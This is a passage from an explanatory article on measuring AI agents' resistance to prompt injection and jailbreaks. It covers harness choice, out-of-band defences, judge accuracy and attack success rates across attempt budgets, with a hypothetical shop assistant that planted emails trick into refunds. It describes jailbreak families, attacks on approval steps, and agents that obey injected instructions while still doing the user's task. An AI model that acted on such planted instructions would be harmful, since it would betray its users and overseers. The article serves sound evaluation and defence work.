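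Neither result applies to Cowork with auto mode switched off. Cowork always runs the probes, so its users never have the unprotected model, but without auto mode they don't have all the safeguards either. Anthropic left this setting out of the browser test because it wanted to compare the raw model with the safest configuration. Its coding tests did measure the probes alone, with mixed results. For Opus 5, the probes cut successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18% and broken scenarios from 13 to 4 out of 40. For Mythos 5, successful attempts barely fell, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Readers therefore can't work out the missing browser figure from the two that Anthropic published.

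The 3.7% is the more relevant figure for a shop that builds its own assistant on Opus 5, since the shop can't assume that Cowork's safeguards come with the model. Even then, the shop's harness, prompt and tools would differ from those in the test. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks in a browser better than Opus 5 did, although the gap is much smaller when measured by scenarios (9 against 11) than by attempts. Opus 5 did better in tests where the models operated a computer's graphical interface. Attackers succeeded in 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 and 2.25% against Sonnet 5, again with thinking on and no safeguards.

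The label "with safeguards" is also too vague, because developers keep changing their safeguards. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, its attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone. The old safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. A report that gave only the model's name and "safeguards on" could have been referring to either of the last two figures.

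Comparisons between developers have a similar problem. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards on an indirect prompt injection benchmark it built with Gray Swan and others, but it tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Attacks still succeeded least often against Opus 5. The set-up probably didn't favour it, but readers can't tell whether each competitor's score is for the model alone or for the model with filters.

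A reader who saw only the title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* would credit the model, but the article correctly explains that the zero attack success rate requires auto mode. That rate also does not carry over to other products that use auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays Johann Rehberger's claim that an attack on auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works 80% of the time. Both results could be right, because the first concerns browsing in Cowork and the second concerns a coding agent that runs programs.

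Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, covers a different system under test. According to Anthropic, the two names refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards. The card's injection tests also include a fallback present in the products, in which a blocking classifier can pass a request to Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1. An attack success rate from such a test can therefore combine the behaviour of two models, and Opus 4.8 had the highest raw rate in July's browser test. Comparing this card's injection figures directly with July's pair wouldn't reliably show whether the newer model is more robust.

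### INFUSE: replaying attacks in another harness

Anthropic's two figures show the effect of changing the safeguards while keeping the same harness. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did roughly the reverse in *INFUSE*. Using 40 tasks and 56 kinds of attack, they planted instructions in the files, settings and command output that coding agents read while working. They ran most of their tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness in which the model acts only by writing command-line commands, one at a time.

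They then took attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent and replayed them in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which give the model separate tools for separate jobs. They kept the model, the task and the attack the same. Of the 456 replayed attacks, 102 (22.4%) still worked. The success rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview in Claude Code.

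Nguyen and colleagues replayed only attacks that had already succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, so they warn against reading the 22.4% result as an attack success rate for each commercial harness. The result also doesn't show that these harnesses are more than four times as safe as Mini-SWE-Agent, because the test left out any attacks that failed there but would have worked in a harness such as Claude Code.

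The omission could matter a great deal. In Mini-SWE-Agent, 46.5% of the relevant attacks worked against GPT-4o-mini, and 18.9% of the successful ones that the team replayed in Claude Code also worked there. If those replays were typical, about 9% of all the relevant attacks would work in both harnesses. Nobody knows how many of the 53.5% that failed in Mini-SWE-Agent would work in Claude Code, so the overall success rate there could in principle be anywhere from about 9% to about 62%.

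Some of the drop may also have little to do with security. An attack selected because it worked once might fail on a second run even in the same harness. And GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of its legitimate tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI during the replays. An agent that gets stuck early may never read the planted text or may be unable to carry out its instructions.

The main INFUSE tests contain a clearer example. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 3.2% of the time, the lowest rate among the 19 models, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues say the figure should not count as robustness. Limits on an agent's time, steps and money therefore belong in the description of the system under test, alongside the seven items above.

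The replays show that some attacks still work after a change of harness and many don't. They also give a reason to distrust model rankings. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far harder to hijack than GPT-4o-mini in Mini-SWE-Agent, but in Claude Code 28.0% of its replayed attacks worked, compared with 18.9% of GPT-4o-mini's. Haiku's figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 25 attacks. If the shop moves its assistant to new agent software, the assistant needs a new test, and multiplying the old rate by 0.224 is not a substitute.

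### Testing a defence outside the model

The shop's 200-euro cap is an out-of-band defence, meaning that ordinary code enforces it outside the model. Progent, a more elaborate example, checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and what values it may pass to them. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to decide where the data may go.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, object that the main evidence for out-of-band defences comes from fixed sets of attacks. Such evidence also made filters and training methods look strong until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks. A program that blocks actions may well be harder to beat than a filter, since an attacker can't get a forbidden action through just by rewording it. But there has been little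 independent testing with attackers who know the program's rules.

The protocol that Narisetty and colleagues propose gives the attacker full knowledge of the policy. The attacker can optimise text against the installed defence, forge the labels that mark data as trusted, or persuade the person who approves unusual actions. The attacker can also look for side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through whether an error occurs. The tester counts harmful actions and measures how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval and how much overhead the defence adds.

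In the shop, the assessor should first read the rules and look for harm an attacker can do without breaking them, including through many small refunds. If every test email asked for 5,000 euros, the cap would stop them all and the assistant would get a perfect score, even though the stranger's 180-euro attack would still work.

If staff approve refunds, the assessor also has to test the approval step. A planted email might influence the explanation that appears beside the "approve" button, and someone who sees 200 requests a day will probably stop reading them. The test should also include ordinary customers' requests, to catch a defence that blocks every refund. The cap also doesn't prevent harmful text. If a planted email makes the assistant tell staff that a supplier has changed its bank details, someone may send money to the wrong account even though the assistant made no forbidden tool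 call.

Narisetty and colleagues ran their first test on Progent. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated workplaces. The benchmark's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, averaged over banking, Slack and office tasks and over three runs.

They then wrote an attack on the part of Progent that relies on a language model. Progent's checks are ordinary code, but a model writes the rules and can update them as the agent works. The attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved, to get this model to permit it. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

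This is encouraging for Progent, but the tailored attack oddly did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The averages include the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without Progent. Over banking and Slack alone, the three figures are roughly 39%, 6% and 4%.

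The protection reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A shop might reasonably reject the protection for these reasons, or choose simpler rules written by a person.

The run covered only a small part of the protocol. It didn't include attacks optimised using the model's internals or attacks that use only permitted actions, and it left open whether Progent would hold with a stronger agent. Leaving out permitted-action attacks seems the most serious gap to us, because the 180-euro refund falls into it. The researchers state these gaps plainly. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own products around this type of defence, and their work hasn't been peer reviewed.

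Nguyen and colleagues also tested Progent, adapted to Mini-SWE-Agent, and got a very different result. It did not measurably reduce successful attacks for any of five models, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. A defence "in the style of" CaMeL made no measurable difference either.

The paper limits these findings to its own adaptations, and the harness may explain the results. Progent expects tool calls with named values, which are easy to check, whereas Mini-SWE-Agent produces free-form commands that can do the same thing in many ways. An assessor therefore has to test the defence as installed, with its actual rules and harness, because published Progent results may not apply to that setup.

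### Public interface or special access

An assessor who uses only the public interface tests the whole system realistically, as a customer or an attacker would use it, but learns little about why an attack failed. Suppose an assessor emails 40 planted instructions to the shop's assistant and none produces a refund. The model may have ignored them all, or it may have followed every one while the payment software rejected the calls. In the second case, a single bug in the payment software could cause serious losses, but the assessor can't tell from outside which case applies. Blocked accounts and unannounced updates can also interrupt a public test.

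Special access lets an assessor examine the layers separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case where this access was unusually deep. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work on most forbidden requests in a domain.

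OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It switched off some protections so that AISI could attack individual parts, disabled the system that bans accounts and built custom configurations in response to AISI's findings. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI tested again.

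AISI's testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Seeing the monitors' reasoning helped AISI find their weaknesses more efficiently. Testing the complete product also revealed configuration flaws that let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. A test of the monitor alone would have missed these flaws because the content never reached the monitor.

OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers don't have this access and that some of the failures would be much harder for them to find. The disabled bans are especially important because, towards the end of the work, developing a universal attack that beat the full system set off many moderation flags. With bans switched on, an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. A success under AISI's conditions shows that the attack exists but tends to overstate how easily someone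 could develop it against the live product. The bans might matter less to an attacker who has many accounts or who gets a finished attack from someone else.

Special access can also make a product look safer than it is. A prototype filter may be stronger than the one that ships, and a custom configuration may leave out the route an attacker would use. The developer decides what to supply, and in this case the developer, OpenAI, also wrote the public account. OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger but gives no success rates from before and after, so readers can't check how much they improved.

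The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined the two approaches to look for ways to hijack ChatGPT Agent. It used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. CAISI found two conventional software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. When it combined them with a hijack of the agent, the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to.

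Separate tests of the software and the model might have rated each weakness as minor. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report, so the 50% figure applies to the version of ChatGPT Agent before the fixes.

The shop could do something similar on a small scale. It could give the assessor a copy of the assistant with filters that can be switched off and logs that record which layer stopped each attack. The assessor would then repeat the most promising attacks on the live assistant, with every protection on, and report the two sets of results separately.

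## A successful attack: what counts and who decides

Calculating an attack success rate requires deciding which attacks succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) separate the success criterion from the judge. The criterion defines what should count as success, such as "the assistant refunds someone who isn't entitled to a refund". The judge, which may be a word list, a program, another language model or a person, decides whether each attack met it. Readers want to know how many attacks met the criterion, but the published rate is the share that the judge marked as successful.

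A precise criterion can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any reply that contains the word "hibiscus", a rule a judge could apply perfectly without learning anything about safety. And under a good criterion, a judge can still miss real successes or count failures as successes, which are false positives. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts, then on average:

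reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In the paper's worked example, half of all attacks actually succeed against each of two systems, and the judge labels about 80% of the replies from each correctly, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge labels as successes 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. A reader would conclude that the second system is less safe, although only the judge's errors differ. The paper also cites a similar case with a real model, in which researchers' judges often mislabelled a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

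False positives matter most when a system is well defended. Suppose 1% of attacks on the shop's assistant really work, and the judge correctly identifies all of them but also marks 5% of the failed attacks as successes. The reported success rate would be 5.95%, and most of the reported successes would be false positives.

### Four ways to judge a jailbreak

**Keyword matching** is the cheapest method. A program searches the reply for phrases that models use when they refuse, and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It therefore records a jailbreak even if the support assistant answers the request for a fraud letter with an unrelated joke.

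*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies to forbidden requests. Keyword matching overrated the replies by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of which jailbreaks worked best on GPT-3.5 Turbo also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39).

They traced much of the problem to jailbreaks' tendency to make a model's answers worse. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so that refusal couldn't explain a bad answer. The jailbreaks that best suppressed refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the least useful answers from Dolphin. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless exam questions. Keyword matching can therefore give its highest scores to attacks that leave the model's answers too poor to be useful.

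**Trained classifiers** are models that learn from examples how to label replies. In the comparison by Souly and colleagues, the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark came close to the human ratings. But a classifier can fail on replies unlike those it learned from. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four trained judges, including HarmBench's, on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, using 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. When the researchers sent the harmful requests unaltered, HarmBench's judge correctly labeled 45% of the replies from one model and 58% from another.

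The title slightly overstates this result. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that make up most of a jailbreak test, which almost any judge recognises. The finding therefore applies to doubtful replies, which can still determine the result for a well-defended system, where clear successes are rare.

Some attacks also unintentionally exploit a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N tries many slightly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful, so it tends to find harmless replies that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them gave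 the same wrong verdict.

**Model judges with a rubric** are general-purpose language models that follow written scoring instructions. Souly and colleagues designed one such rubric, StrongREJECT, to measure how much a reply would help the person who asked. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is:

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

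Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness. (This s is not the system prompt.) Any refusal scores 0. For other responses, s + c runs from 2 to 10, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 gives a score from 0 to 1.

Suppose the support assistant writes the fraud letter, and the judge gives it 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. Then z = (1 − 0)(4 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.625. If the assessor counts scores above 0.5 as successes, the attack succeeded. With a 3 for specificity, z would be exactly 0.5 and the same attack would have failed. Under the rubric, an unsure judge should choose the higher rating, which makes borderline replies more likely to count as successes.

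The rubric, when applied by GPT-4o-mini, had the smallest average error of the nine judges, 0.077. That figure is for the rubric and the model together, so an assessor who gives the same instructions to a different model has to check the accuracy again.

**Human review** is the usual standard for checking the other three. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test in which three expert annotators reached 95% agreement on 100 pairs of requests and replies. The best of six automated judges, an early GPT-4, scored 88%, though newer models may do better.

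Labellers can agree closely because they follow the same instructions, but those instructions may still be wrong for the purpose. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its information was false. StrongREJECT is meant to measure useful help, so two careful teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same reply. Human review is also expensive. Souly and colleagues stopped collecting labels when their $2,500 budget ran out.

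### The Oldenburg and Chalmers study

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much the choice of judge can matter. The researchers, from the universities of Oldenburg and Chalmers, are a different group from the INFUSE team. They tried eight attacks on three older open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection.

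Their judges were keyword matching, a classifier from earlier research, and Qwen3-30B using the StrongREJECT rubric. For the classifier and Qwen3-30B, a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The percentages below combine the three models, so each is a share of 150 cases.

| Attack | General method | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Translates the request into a language with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
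| PAIR | Uses a second model to refine the request | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | Has the target model rephrase the request | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | Sets the request inside nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | Searches for a suffix that weakens refusal | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts through many generations | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | Adds arguments for complying | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
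| In-context attack | Puts examples of harmful answers before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The low-resource-language attack ranked first under two judges and last under the third. It translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the replies back into English. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final replies and found that 31 only put the request back into English, probably because Vicuna treated the prompt as a translation task. When asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, for example, it returned a clumsy version of the request.

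Keyword matching counts a reply as a successful attack if it contains no refusal phrase, even when it gives no specific help. The StrongREJECT rubric treats such a reply as a refusal and scores it 0. Earlier researchers had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce that result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

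The rubric judge was more lenient than the classifier on DeepInception, where it found 56 successes and the classifier found none. The classifier may miss harmful content in a story, the rubric judge may be too generous, or the two may apply different criteria. To tell whether either judge is wrong, someone would have to label the individual replies independently and count each judge's errors. The 31 translations are good evidence against keyword matching if the criterion is useful help, but there is no equivalent check for DeepInception.

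The rubric judge's top ranking for persuasive prompts is also somewhat suspect, because Qwen3-30B both wrote those prompts and judged the replies to them. The same model guided PAIR's search. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues disclose this overlap and recommend a separate final judge where possible.

In a second experiment, they sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without any jailbreak. In the main test, a single try at each unaltered request had produced no successes under any judge. With 100 replies to choose from, keyword matching reported success on 100% of requests, the classifier on 80% and the rubric judge on 50%. An informal manual review found success on about 42%. Keyword matching had accepted some incoherent replies that contained words from the request.

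Repeating a request gives both the model more chances to comply and the judge more chances to make a mistake. In the team's illustration, if errors are independent, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies would count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries each, even if every reply had failed.

The study covers only three small models and 50 requests, and the team didn't repeat the full experiment or claim statistical significance. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts against independent human labels, and the records don't fully show which replies each judge received. The attacks also had different numbers of tries, and changing the attempts reversed the order of two of them. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% matters despite these substantial limits, but neither figure can safely be applied to the shop's assistant. A stronger model that reads Zulu well, for example,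 might answer the request instead of translating it.

### Checking what an injected agent did

To judge an injection, the assessor can often check an action instead of interpreting a reply. For the support assistant, the assessor could connect a dummy payment system, plant the stranger's email and run the morning summary. A program would then look for a refund to the stranger's account. The attack succeeds only if the assistant calls the tool and makes the refund, whether or not it writes "refund issued".

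An agent may produce the evidence expected from a successful attack while doing its ordinary work. If the planted email came from a customer who was owed 180 euros anyway, a refund wouldn't prove that the attack worked. The assessor should therefore run the same task without the attack and choose an outcome that legitimate work wouldn't produce.

Nguyen and colleagues used both kinds of judge in INFUSE, their test of injections against coding agents. Programs inspected each test environment for evidence such as stolen files or altered credentials, while GPT-4o-mini read the record of what the agent did. The average attack success rate over 19 models was 15.4% when judged by the programs and 19.6% when judged by GPT-4o-mini.

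The program and the model judge disagreed on 10.8% of runs. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, only the model judge recorded a success. The researchers read 50 disputed runs and found mostly partial compliance, where the agent had adopted the attacker's goal without finishing the job. Where only the program recorded a success, the agent had usually left matching evidence by coincidence.

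For some models, the model judge gave a lower rate than the programs did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate under the model judge, at 3.2%, but only the seventh lowest under the programs, at 11.4%. Someone ranking the models would need to say which judge they used.

The team also had people label 219 runs without seeing the automated verdicts. GPT-4o-mini found only 60% of the successes that people identified, and 71% of the runs it flagged were real successes. A majority vote of three models from different companies found 95% of the successes, and 93% of the runs it flagged were real. Nearly half the sample came from runs on which those three models had disagreed, so the figures don't give error rates for the whole benchmark. The vote worked far better here than combining judges did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. One likely reason is that it's easier to agree on whether an agent changed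 a file than on whether a paragraph is harmful.

### Hard cases

A harmful answer can be factually useless. Suppose a model gives confident, detailed instructions for making a poison, but they wouldn't work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* would count this as a successful attack because the model complied. StrongREJECT aims to measure useful help, but it would probably count this as a success too, because its rubric rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and a judge may not know the chemistry. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cites work by Panfilov and colleagues on models that deliberately give false but harmful-sounding answers, which fool automated judges.

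Whether an attack counts as successful depends on the kind of harm. For poison instructions, accuracy matters a great deal, and only an expert may be able to assess it. A threatening letter is harmful as written, so the assessor has nothing further to verify. Assessors can handle both cases by recording separately whether the model complied and whether its answer would help someone cause harm.

An agent may start a forbidden action and then be blocked. Suppose a planted email gets the support assistant to request a 5,000-euro refund, and the payment software rejects it. A check of the payment records would show that the attack failed. INFUSE instructed its human labellers to count partial and unsuccessful attempts as compliance, so they would classify the agent as having complied. Both verdicts are correct because the attacker hijacked the model but the application prevented the loss, so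 a review should report both.

If the assistant pays the stranger 180 euros and then tells staff that the email contained suspicious instructions, the attack has still succeeded, because the money has gone. Under INFUSE's labelling rules, too, an agent counts as having recognised and refused an attack only if it didn't act on it. The warning does matter for severity, because staff may be able to reverse the payment. Some red-teaming competitions count an attack as successful only if the agent also conceals it from the user.

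Under INFUSE's rules, noticing or discussing an injection is not compliance, so an agent that merely quotes the planted text in its summary has not complied. A judge that searches for words from the attack would wrongly count the quotation as a successful attack.

### Resistance and usefulness

A review needs to report the attack success rate alongside the system's utility, the share of legitimate tasks it completes. If a shop replaced its assistant with a program that answered every message with "I can't help with that", no attack would succeed, but the program would be worthless.

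Assessors should measure utility both with and without an attack. Suppose the shop's assistant completes 90 of 100 ordinary tasks, but only 75 when the assessor repeats them with planted emails in the inbox. Its utility is 90% without attack and 75% under attack. The second figure captures harm that the attack success rate can miss, such as when an agent ignores the attacker's request for money but also abandons the customer's complaint.

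The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. If the assistant refused six of the 100 ordinary tasks, the rate is 6%, and its other four failures were different kinds of mistakes. The test should include innocent messages that look a little like attacks, such as a customer asking the shop to ignore her last email and refund the kettle instead. INFUSE reports a refusal rate of at most 1.0% for every model, but this counts refusals in runs that contained an attack, so it is not a false-refusal rate.

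The results from Nguyen and colleagues show why attack success rate and utility should be read together. Under the model judge, only 8.4% of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but its utility fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. GPT-5 completed 94.3% of its users' tasks under attack, while 26.3% of attacks succeeded. It often carried out the attacker's instructions alongside the user's, so many of the victims would have received the work they asked for and had little reason to suspect an attack. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a lower attack success rate than GPT-5, at 16.8%, but it completed only 17.5% of tasks even without an attack, so it may have been too weak to complete some of the attacker's tasks either.

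Defences can raise or lower utility. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to attack, explicit warnings against planted instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Utility fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B but rose by 42.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, perhaps because planted text no longer diverted it from its tasks. A shop couldn't predict from the average how this defence would affect its own model's utility.

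Utility also needs a criterion and a judge. Without attacks, average utility in INFUSE was 63.2% when measured by the model judge but 35.8% when measured by programs that tested the finished work. An assessor who used the programs before adding a defence and the model judge afterwards could make a defence that reduces utility appear to increase it.

A test can reward false refusals if its set of "harmful" requests is badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 such requests from another study and found ordinary questions among them, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A system that answered the harmless questions would receive a higher attack success rate, and its developer could lower that rate by making it refuse them.

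## Attack success rate: attempts, cost and uncertainty

An attack success rate (ASR) can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of the attacker's goals that are achieved in at least one attempt. Readers easily miss the difference because both appear as percentages under the same name. The share of goals can only stay level or rise as the attacker gets more tries at each goal (the attempt budget, k).

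### From one attempt to many

Suppose an assessor picks n goals and makes k attempts at each. Let J(i, t) be 1 if the judge marks attempt t at goal i as a success, and 0 otherwise. Then:

ASR per attempt = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σₜ J(i, t)

ASR within k attempts = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₜ J(i, t)

Here maxₜ J(i, t) is 1 if at least one of the k attempts at goal i worked.

For the shop's support assistant, the assessor might set ten goals, such as getting a refund for a stranger or obtaining another customer's address, and send 20 emails for each. If five of the 200 emails work, the ASR per attempt is 2.5%. If all five work on the same goal, the ASR within 20 attempts is 10%. If each works on a different goal, it is 50%. The ASR per attempt is 2.5% whether the assistant has one bad weakness or five.

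Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while jailbreak studies usually report the share of goals achieved. In reviewing the literature, they often found the definition ambiguous and the calculation missing from the published code.

A simple formula connects the two rates. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

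P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In their study of jailbreak benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success on every attempt. After 90 attempts, the attacker has about a 60% chance of at least one success.

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, but an attacker who learns from failures can raise it. It also assumes that one failure reveals nothing about the next attempt, which is wrong if the attacker sends 20 nearly identical emails and a filter recognises their shared wording. Using the average p to predict the result of a whole test also assumes that every goal is equally hard.

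### Testing the formula on Claude Opus 4.5

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's flagship model of November 2025, show how wrong these assumptions can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates at three attempt limits on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections.

| Attempts | Published ASR | Formula, with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
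| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula is roughly right at ten attempts and far too high at 100. Goals of unequal difficulty would produce this pattern. Imagine a test with ten goals and independent attempts:

| Goals | Chance per attempt | Expected losses within 10 | Expected losses within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five easier goals | 9% each | 3.05 | 5.00 |
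| Two hard goals | 1% each | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Three goals these attacks can't reach | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All ten | 4.7% on average | 3.24 (32%) | 6.27 (63%) |

Most first-try successes come from the easier goals. By the hundredth attempt, the attacker has almost certainly achieved those, so the total rises only as the attacker achieves the hard ones. The same thing happens with any mixture of difficulties. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p increases, so its average over unequal goals is always below its value at the average p. If attempts are independent and the attacker doesn't learn, applying the formula to the average p therefore gives an upper limit on the overall success rate.

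The ten goals are invented, and other mixtures would fit the published figures about as well. The curve would also flatten if attempts tended to fail together. The figures therefore don't show that 37% of the benchmark's goals were impossible to achieve, because an attacker might have achieved some of them on the 300th attempt.

A buyer can still learn much more from the curve than from any one point on it. A buyer who saw only the 4.7% might consider the model safe enough for an inbox, but applying the formula would lead them to expect attackers to achieve nearly every goal. Not all developers publish the curve. In a comparison of safety documents, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks.

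Even when the attempt budget is stated, a success rate can mislead if it uses a different unit. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5, it gave its attacker 100 attempts at each browser environment, but the resulting 1.4% with improved safeguards is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments broken. That is an average of 1.4 successes per environment. In principle, the attacker could have broken every environment about once, or 1.4% of them on every attempt. The 1.4% and the 63% describe the same model, and much of the gap between them could come from the difference in units.

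### Claude Opus 5 and its rivals

For newer models, Anthropic has replaced Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark with another from Gray Swan, Indirect Prompt Injection, because Claude models were scoring at or near the maximum on the older one. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. Its 1,130 attacks are designed to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. They come from a red-teaming competition and were selected because they transferred well between models.

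A single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates within 15 attempts, including a figure for Claude Fable 5 from The Decoder, were:

| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
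| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models, because competitors attacked that model while the organisers were collecting the attacks. The formula's estimates from the single-attempt rates are again too high, at about 3% for Opus 5 and 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

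Opus 5's results are impressive, and its lead over the other developers' models is too large to be explained by rounding. But with only 28 scenarios, the gaps among the top three Claude models are probably too small to rank them. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so "within 15 attempts" describes an attacker who tries 15 prepared texts without adapting each one to earlier failures.

Anthropic's other tests of Opus 5 show how unevenly successes can fall. The 0.54% rate for attacks on the unprotected model in a computer's graphical interface came from about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally hard, the formula would have predicted successes in about nine of them. An engineer who saw only the 0.54% would look for a faint weakness across all the scenarios, when it would be more useful to read the one where the attacks succeeded.

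The same clustering explains why the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the browser test was wider when measured by attempts than by scenarios. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios, while 12 succeeded against Sonnet 5 in nine scenarios.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on how many a real attacker could make. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests, which allow up to 200 attempts per scenario, as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and risk detection each time they try. That reasoning is sound for a bank that investigates every blocked transfer, but it is less reassuring for the shop, where a stranger can send 100 complaints from 100 addresses and staff may never look at the ones that fail.

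A poisoned web page changes the calculation again, because the attacker writes one text and many agents read it. If a page has a 0.2% chance of hijacking each of 5,000 visiting agents, the expected number of victims is ten. But agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same text, so the victims would probably be spread unevenly across such pages. Most pages might hijack no agents, while an occasional one might hijack thousands.

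### What a zero means

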